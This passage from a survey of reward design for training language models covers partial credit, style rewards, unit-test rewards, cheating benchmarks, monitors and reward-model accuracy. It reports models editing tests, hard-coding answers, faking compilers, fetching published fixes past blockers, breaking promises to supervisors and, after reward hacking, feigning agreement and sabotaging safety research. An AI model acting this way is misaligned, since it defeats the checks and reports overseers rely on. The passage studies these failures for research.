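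The table gives Verma's timeline. Exact match is the share of answers that fully match the reference, averaged over several sets of questions not used in training.

| Step | Training score | Exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Outputs grew until they hit the length limit |
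| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit doubled |

The training score and exact match are on different scales, so comparing 0.50 with 19.9% means little. The warning sign was that accuracy fell while the training score looked good.

Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but it more likely learned to search once and answer from whatever came back. The formula penalised searching, and at step 1,000 the agent was making only about one search per question. This would hurt accuracy most on questions that require facts from two pages. In an earlier experiment, allowing the agent four turns had raised accuracy on such questions by about 15 points.

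Verma first attributed the collapse to output length. At step 1,302 the agent's outputs were being cut off at the length limit, so Verma doubled it. The run collapsed again at step 1,416, and Verma concluded that the reward's structure was at fault. Accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000, which is further evidence against length as the original cause. But the reward's structure may not fully explain the collapse either, because a later run that kept the plain sum did not collapse, though its results were worse than the repaired version's.

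### Making the extra points conditional

The repair multiplied the four behavioural terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behavioural terms),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. To see the effect, suppose the behavioural terms add up to +0.4 for a well-behaved attempt and −0.2 for a careless one.

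| Answer | Behavioural terms | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (F1 = 0) | +0.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Half right (F1 = 0.5) | +0.4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Right (F1 = 1) | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Right (F1 = 1) | +0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

Under the plain sum, a well-behaved but half-right answer scores higher than a careless but right one. With the gate, the right answer scores higher, and a wrong answer earns no reward for being well-behaved.

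It also has weaknesses. The wrong date in the earlier example has an F1 of 0.67, which opens the gate to 0.44, more than half its value for a right answer. A completely wrong answer receives neither the bonus nor the penalties, so nothing discourages an agent from making malformed searches on a question it can't answer. If the penalties were large enough, a wrong answer would even score higher than a right one. With penalties totaling −1.5, for example, a right answer would earn −0.10 and a completely wrong one 0.

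Verma tested the design by removing parts of it. With F1 alone, the agent made many pointless searches and collapsed by about step 600, which suggests that the behavioural terms were useful. Other experiments rescaled every part of the reward to the same variance, but none of the four rescaled versions beat the gated reward. Verma thinks this is because rescaling made correctness just one of several equally important parts.

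It is less clear how much accuracy the gate recovered. The best version, which combined the gate with a method for keeping the agent's outputs varied, averaged 30.8% in one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset and 23.1% in another. Verma has not reconciled the two results, and the difference between them is larger than the original fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. That fall may be partly noise. Early evaluations used about 36 questions from each of six datasets, so the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about four points.

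### A legal model rewarded for style

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested what happens when style points are the whole reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was

1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length in words,

with each quantity expressed as standard deviations above or below the starting model's average and capped at three. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on whether that line was right, wrong or missing.

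| Step | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.0073 |

The number of right answers fell from 42 to 28, a drop of a little over twice the standard error if the two sets of answers were independent. The difference between the first two proxy figures is negligible because each figure comes from a single training batch.

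GRPO software usually reports KL divergence as an average per token. If the tiny value logged here is such an average, it adds up to about 1 over a typical answer of 140 tokens, which is a noticeable change. Either way, the KL penalty hardly restrained the model. At a weight of 0.02, the divergence logged at step 45 gave a penalty of about 0.00015, while the proxy reward had risen by 0.26.

By the end of training, at step 476, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because only 10.9% of responses still contained an answer line, down from 90.0%. The model got 65.7% of those roughly 35 answers right, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

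Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long and citation-heavy text with or without an answer line. But then the line doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no reason to drop it unless responses with answers tend to be shorter.

A simpler explanation is that many responses probably hit the length limit before the model could write the answer line. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens, but the length reward kept rising until a response reached about 308 words, too long to fit. Average length grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 in the second half of training. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this possibility and say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle it. Raising the limit for the search agent had ruled out length as the root cause,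 but here length was part of the reward.

They also built a separate score to detect empty legal style, using the same three features as the reward. It depended almost entirely on length, so it rose to near its maximum and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A check on citation format was no better. All 12 case names it extracted from the trained model's responses passed, but only a case database could show whether those cases existed.

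None of the proposed repairs has been tested. One adds a correctness term worth +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on style, against an average of about 1.0 late in training, so Sahoo and Shenk calculate that the new term needs a weight above 2. That weight is enough only if the answer is certain to be right. At the starting model's 55.6% accuracy, the correctness term averages 0.11 per answer, and the weight would have to be about 19 for a bare answer to match that average of 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest asking for the answer first and stopping the reward for length well below the limit, which would be simpler.

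### Graded and all-or-nothing scores for factual accuracy

Partial credit can also go wrong when it rewards only accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards intended to reduce false statements. VeriScore, which gives partial credit, splits a reply into separate claims and scores the share that retrieved documents support. The paper's own binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the whole reply and the documents, and 0 otherwise. The results below are for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a language model to estimate which replies people would prefer.

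| Training reward | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Both rewards cut false claims by a similar amount, but VeriScore lowered the general quality of replies much more, probably because padding can raise the score. A reply with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.80, and adding ten obvious truths raises that to 0.90 without correcting either error. With the binary reward, the reply earns 0 until both errors are gone, however much padding it contains. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore tended to write vaguer, more general text.

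The binary reward can also be exploited, because a very short reply contradicts nothing and so earns 1. When the KL penalty was weak, the model did this and its AlpacaEval score fell. Tripling the penalty prevented it. "I don't know" also earns 1, the same as a right answer, so the KL penalty is needed to keep the model answering questions. This worked fairly well in the main experiment, where the average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

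The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of all-or-nothing scoring, because the binary reward also judges the reply as a whole and looks for contradictions instead of support. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to 0 or 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, quality still suffered. Such a cut-off can give full credit to a reply with several unsupported claims, so padding still helps. VeriScore also did less damage to the smaller model, lowering AlpacaEval scores by 3.3 points on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compared with 12.5 on the larger one. The general benchmarks were not fully independent checks, because the researchers used them to decide when to stop training.

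### Independent and conditional points

If a model can earn points whether or not its answer is right, it can give up accuracy to earn them. Making those points conditional on a right answer means they mainly affect which right answers the model learns to give. The gate counts good behaviour only in proportion to F1, and the binary reward gives credit for a true claim only if there are no errors elsewhere. Independent points are less dangerous when they measure the goal closely, as the overlap between two boxes does.

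The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much accuracy a conditional reward preserves. Only Verma directly compared a plain sum with a gated one, using one small model and evaluations that gave conflicting results. Verma estimates that confirming a 5-point difference between two training methods takes about 16 runs of each. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once and never tried a conditional reward.

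Conditional points also bring back the problem that partial credit was meant to solve. If every attempt fails, none earns these points and the model again learns nothing. Verma recommends first training on worked examples, or starting with easier tasks, until the model succeeds some of the time. For agents that carry out long tasks, such as filling in web forms, Verma would penalize invalid or unsafe actions whether or not the task succeeds. Verma would give credit for progress only when a program confirms that a field contains the correct value, since an agent rewarded just for filling in fields could keep doing so without ever submitting the form. Efficiency bonuses would depend on finishing the task or making confirmed progress.

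## Unit tests as the reward for writing software

Verma advised giving credit on long tasks only for progress that a program can confirm. Software often comes with such a program, because developers write automated tests to catch their own mistakes. A designer can run those tests on a model's code and set the reward at 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

### What a test suite leaves open

A *unit test* runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. Suppose the specification requires a function that identifies leap years, and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct function passes, but so does one that treats every fourth year as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900, and one that only stores the three expected answers.

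A function that answers yes or no for each year from 1 to 9999 can behave in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ different ways. Each test halves the number, so three tests leave 2⁹⁹⁹⁶, only one of which meets the specification. A test for 1900 would catch a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, but a function that stores the tested answers could store a fourth answer. The same problem exists when people write the code, though a programmer who is trying to meet the specification seldom writes a function that is right only on the tested inputs. Under reinforcement learning, such functions can spread even if they appear only occasionally at first.

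Most of the training discussed here involves *coding agents*, models that edit files and run commands over many steps. An agent has more ways to pass than a model answering a mathematics question, because it may be able to change the tests, write code that recognises the tested inputs, or find somebody else's solution.

The tests can also be faulty. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes building training tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed on GitHub. A program restores the code to its state before the fix and keeps the tests that came with the fix. The task is usable if these tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This check shows that the tests distinguish the two versions, but not that they match the written instructions. Some tests checked behaviour that the instructions never mentioned, and others required the agent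 to reproduce a typo, so they gave correct solutions a reward of 0.

The team used a language-model agent to filter out such tasks. Bad tasks were much more common among those a model had never solved than among those it solved often, so a task can look hard because nobody could pass its tests by following the instructions. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

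### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a high test score can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each check a single feature. A hidden set of tests checks the features in combination. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test can require all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

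The measure is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. It is a proxy gap in which the hidden tests represent the intended goal.

In about 2,000 runs with agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers, nearly all visible scores were close to the maximum, but hidden scores varied widely. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the system searched for better versions of the program.

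Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in complicated ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

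Models that scored lower on a general knowledge test had larger gaps. Their visible scores nearly matched those of stronger models, so a team that switched to a cheaper model and watched only the visible tests would have noticed little difference.

Four of the programs show how different the causes of a gap can be.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
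| C compiler that returns stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The program in the first row detected the visible test programs and returned outputs that the agent had computed in advance, so it was not a compiler. The same run had earlier produced a working compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search kept the version with the higher visible score. Wahi's best-of-n calculation shows the same failure under heavy selection.

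More search didn't reliably close the gap in *SpecBench*. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had an agent speed up small programs for graphics processors. They compared the speed of each program alone, which the agent tried to improve, with the speed of a full training job that used it. After ten steps, the share of tasks in which the program alone ran faster was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share in which the full job did. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Part of this difference may be harmless, since an improvement to one small program can be too slight to speed up the whole job.

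### Gaming or failure to integrate

A similar objection applies to the main *SpecBench* results. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time. If each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others, then even without gaming, three-feature tests pass 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, which is 17 points below the rate for single-feature tests.

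This arithmetic can't explain the largest gaps. When the visible score is 98%, it predicts 94% on three-feature tests, so a gap of 40 points or more means that features that work alone fail when combined. In the database in the table, for example, the grouping routine could not find columns that the joining routine had created, because the two shared no record of them.

Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, while failures to connect features and missed edge cases were much more common. They attribute the database failure to optimising for separate checks, not to deliberate hacking. The human-supervised compiler supports this reading. Its developer had tested it on a standard collection of over 900 valid C programs and never on *SpecBench*. Nearly all of its gap came from accepting invalid programs, an error the standard collection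 doesn't check for.

Adding combination tests to the visible set gave agents an incentive to combine features, but it did not reliably narrow the gap. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three of them. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Some of it is therefore due to inability rather than a missing incentive. A high gap is poor evidence that an agent was trying to cheat, although the broad definition of reward hacking covers all of these cases because it doesn't require intent.

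### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by making it impossible to pass the tests honestly. It took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has real bugs in large projects. A language model changed the tests to conflict with the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test for a leap-year function might require 2023 to be a leap year. In the "conflicting" version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different result for the same input, so the tests also contradict each other.

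The agent's instructions are to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Passing the altered tests therefore violates the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues removed any task where either the original correct fix or an empty submission passed the altered tests. This left 349 tasks in each version, alongside 103 from LiveCodeBench.

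GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Most violations by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as writing code that gave special answers to the tested inputs or interfered with how the tests compared values.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected cheating on the short problems. The loosest version told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so an agent that passed the tests was partly following instructions. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on over 85% of the conflicting tasks under this version and under a second one that dropped the demand to pass the tests. The strictest version, which told them to stop and report a bad test, reduced the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Much of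 the cheating under looser instructions may therefore reflect a guess that the user cares most about the tests. Strict wording helped less on the larger SWE-bench projects, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better for OpenAI's models. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. This resembles the effect of giving credit for "I don't know". An agent that can only pass or fail has no way to report that the task is faulty. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

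### Whether stronger models cheat more

*SpecBench* found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. The results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different things. Building a program whose parts work together takes skill, so stronger models do better on the hidden tests. Passing an impossible test by cheating also takes skill, so a weak model may try and fail. Consistent with this, agents cheated more often on tasks that were easy in their original form.

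Factors other than capability also affect how much models cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a June evaluation in which the research organisation METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The AI security company Gray Swan found, in a tracker published in December, that the newest models cheat far less. Developers can train against cheating once they measure it, so a rising trend up to 2025 is weak grounds for predicting how the next model will behave.

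### How shortcuts spread during training

These benchmarks test finished models, but *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the behaviour emerging while a model was still being trained on the reward. Alibaba trained the coding model on GitHub bugs that had already been fixed. Because the real fix for each bug is public, an agent that can find it doesn't need to solve the task. The Qwen Team had removed the best-known leak, later versions of the code left inside the task's files. As training went on and the model became more capable, it found other ways to retrieve the fix over the network. Cutting off the network would have stopped this, but agents also need it to install packages and read documentation.

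The team instead added a blocker, a rule that stops commands that appear to download from a code repository and tells the agent why. In the run with the blocker, the agent learned to work longer, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. The team inspected the agent's actions by hand and concluded that the rule had effectively eliminated the cheating. The report gives no rate of cheating for either run, so its evidence that the cheating disappeared is weaker than its evidence that it emerged. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports the same kind of shortcut in its own training, where the agent retrieved the reference solution from the project's history.

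*The Verification Horizon* reports how often a later Qwen model's attempts at training tasks passed. Overall, 60.0% did. Attempts that tampered with the tests or the software that ran them passed less often, which suggests that the protections against tampering mostly worked. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up only 4.3% of the total, but 72.3% of them passed, so reinforcement learning would tend to make them more common.

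The team then trained the model with a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, looks for suspicious ways of getting information, and reduces the reward for the steps involved. After each stage of training, a language-model reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its first row is the sum of the other two.

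| Share of all attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests but solved many more tasks without a flagged shortcut. A team that chose between the two by pass rate would have picked the one that took more flagged shortcuts.

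The size of the improvement is less certain because the same monitor shaped the training and scored the results, the kind of interference that Pombal and colleagues found among translation metrics. A solution that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would count as a clean pass. The 40.2% figure may also understate what the unmonitored model could do, since some of its flagged attempts might have succeeded without the shortcut.

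*hacktrace* (2026) avoids part of this problem by checking the code against additional tests. In several training runs without a penalty for cheating, the model ended up passing the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but all the tests on under 2%. The paper proposes a detector that reads the model's internal activity while it writes and lowers the reward when it finds signs of a shortcut. In a repeat with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this penalty cut cheating by 94.5 points and raised honest solutions by 36.6. In the main experiment, however, at least two runs with the penalty still ended in cheating. In one of them, the model passed the visible tests on 91.7% of problems and all the tests on 6.7%.

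### What the model learns besides the shortcut

A shortcut learned on one kind of task can carry over to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a number puzzle whose checker they could exploit, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. It also tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. One 7-billion-parameter model's rate of exploitative solutions on HumanEval rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages. Another model's rate was still 3% after the examples and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning.

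The effects can extend beyond programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible shortcuts and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. When the model learned to exploit the tests, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage safety research. One explanation is that a model repeatedly rewarded for doing what it knows its developers don't want learns to disregard their wishes more generally.

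This explanation suggests an easy remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learns the shortcut, but using it no longer goes against the instructions, and in the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop. The tests still produce false positives, however. Højmark and colleagues also cite *Conditional misalignment* (2026) as evidence that inoculation prompting can still produce undesirable behaviour, which may stay hidden until something in the context triggers it.

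Training on a test-based reward might also teach a model to work out what the grader will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could write special answers for the tests but doesn't because it expects a grader to notice. Conversely, a simple game-playing program can exploit its score without any concept of a reward.

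Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for the task whenever the grader rewards good work. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, to teach it that OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared how often each copy used a given style. If the model follows the grader, each copy should use the style it learned the grader prefers more often than the other copy does, and if the model follows users, the difference should be reversed. Teaching only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model might reasonably infer that users share it.

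They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its wishes conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or the law. The results changed much less over the run when neither party to the conflict was the grader. The trend toward siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

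In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke its promise after reading each kind of document.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

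The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version could be more honest than the early one, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained with unit tests as the reward until they learned to alter the tests. On short programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader averaged 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned the shortcuts these models had learned, so the change seems to go beyond a few memorised tricks.

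The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The attempt found no such effect. The two models differ in more than one way, so this result doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it does show that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

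The variety of the training may affect what an agent learns. An agent trained on one project can score by learning that project's quirks. If the same number of attempts is spread over a thousand projects, each quirk earns reward too rarely to become established, while a habit of working out what the tests check can earn reward in all of them. In *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of this effect, enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that greater variety, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments.

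This fits the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, in which wrong answers were most likely to persist through training when they were accepted on every problem. Varied training therefore protects against narrow shortcuts but may encourage general ones. It also makes agents useful on new tasks, so developers are unlikely to give it up.

### Hidden tests, blockers and richer verifiers

Hiding the tests from the agent is the simplest repair. In *ImpossibleBench*, this brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, since tests help show what the code should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored scores on the ordinary tasks, though agents could still hard-code answers for the inputs they saw. As a compromise, *SpecBench* suggests showing agents some tests for guidance and judging the result with a separate hidden set.

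Hidden tests work best as a check that plays no part in training. If their results are used as the reward, training will still favour wrong code that happens to pass, even though the agent can't read the tests. Hidden tests also don't distinguish copied solutions from original ones.

Blockers and monitors deal with copying because they check how the agent reached its answer, but they only catch what their designers have anticipated or a reviewer has found. Language models used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short *ImpossibleBench* problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger ones, where a violation could pass as an effort to stay compatible with older code. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning is riskier. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that an accidental penalty of this kind made openly discussed shortcuts 61% less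 common, but it does not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Designers can also make the verifier harder to attack. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, treats all code from the agent as potentially hostile and runs it without permission to read the expected outputs or write to the file that records the reward. When a task asks for a software upgrade, the verifier queries the running system instead of relying on a settings file. The developers also attacked their own verifiers before using them. These measures protect the scoring process but don't expand what the tests cover.

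A richer verifier checks more of the intended goal. For web pages, *The Verification Horizon* compares a language-model judge that reads the code and looks at screenshots with one that also operates the page in a browser. Models trained with the first judge raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. With the second, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

Formal proof goes further than unit tests because it can cover every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains models to write programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification. The reward includes an integrity audit that can overrule the proof checker. Success on DafnyBench, a set of such problems, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Requiring a proof would have exposed the function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, if the specification included the rule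 about 1900. As with Lean, somebody still has to check that the formal specification matches what the user meant, and few software projects have one.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers. Its experience supports the advice to keep rebuilding, since agents found new routes to the published fixes after the team closed the old ones. The general claim is harder to establish. The team cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behaviour. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case. It can require a proof with each program and reject any program without one, although this will also reject some correct code.

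## Judging a reward model by its accuracy

Developers still use learned reward models where no program can check the output. The direct way to choose one is to train a policy with each candidate and have people compare the results, but this requires a full training run per candidate. Developers usually measure accuracy instead, which is the share of test cases in which the reward model gives its highest score to the output that people preferred or that is known to be right. This test uses a fixed set of outputs and requires no training. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare ROUGE with their reward model.

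### Equal accuracy, different errors

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. It pairs a better response with a worse one, so random scoring gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the random score to 25%. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original.

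Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors affect training more than others. Suppose a policy has four possible replies to a question, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Reply | True quality | Starting probability | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.0 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Fluent, with a key fact wrong | 0.4 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
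| Vague | 0.3 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Off topic | 0.0 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Four replies make six pairs. Reward model A misorders only the two worst replies and reward model B only the two best, so both have an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. Before training, the policy's replies have an average true quality of 0.51. Long training moves probability to the reply the reward model scores highest, which raises the average towards 1.0 with model A and lowers it towards 0.4 with model B.

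*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind, involving two language models that explain their reasons before choosing the better of two responses. RRM-32B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, at 74.7% to 74.1% on one benchmark and 88.5% to 87.9% on RewardBench 2. Lai and colleagues then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But in separate tests of science, coding and other skills, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

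They attribute this to RRM-32B more often reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a judge might choose the more sympathetic of two replies because it has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge can earn reward by adding bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On the first benchmark, the stated reasons did not match a reference explanation in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. This comparison covers only two judges, which also differ in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them, so it unsurprisingly had the lowest mismatch rate of all the models tested.

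Training a judge on verdicts alone can make this problem worse. When Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its mismatch rate also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons matched the reference gave 76.3% accuracy and a 29.2% mismatch rate, and judges trained this way produced better policies. Shao and colleagues had fixed their proof verifier similarly, by checking the flaws it reported as well as its grade.

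### Accuracy and the trained policy

To measure how well accuracy predicts the result of training, researchers need a true reward to compare against, and nobody has one for human preferences. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic one instead in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of true and proxy rewards.

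For each combination, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

The following ratio gives the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the true reward itself: (true reward after optimising the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward at the start).

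They optimised with best-of-n and PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and ran PPO without a KL penalty. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. They also checked where the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if it always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

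Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if the proxy were simply the true reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. The relation they derived simplifies to

s = sin²(π(a − ½)),

where a is the accuracy and s is the average gain in true reward for each extra point of proxy score. An accuracy of 75% gives s = 0.5, and 90% gives about 0.9. Under these assumptions, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. The measured results included clear exceptions. With one choice of true reward, heavier best-of-n selection hardly ever lowered the true score, while with another it lowered the score for nearly every proxy, even where the accuracies were similar. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so some of the errors must have been concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

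How well accuracy predicted the outcome depended on the choice of test pairs. For best-of-n, it predicted best when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, pairs comparing a very good response with a middling one worked best, probably because PPO moves the policy further and so depends more on correct scores among good outputs. The correlation for PPO also weakened as Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the test prompts. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. Using five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly, but with PPO the benefit largely disappeared when Wen and colleagues held the number of human comparisons constant.

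The synthetic design is limited because all ten reward models came from the same base model and differed only in how many labels were reversed. Commercial and open reward models also differ in their training data and base models, so their errors may be less alike.

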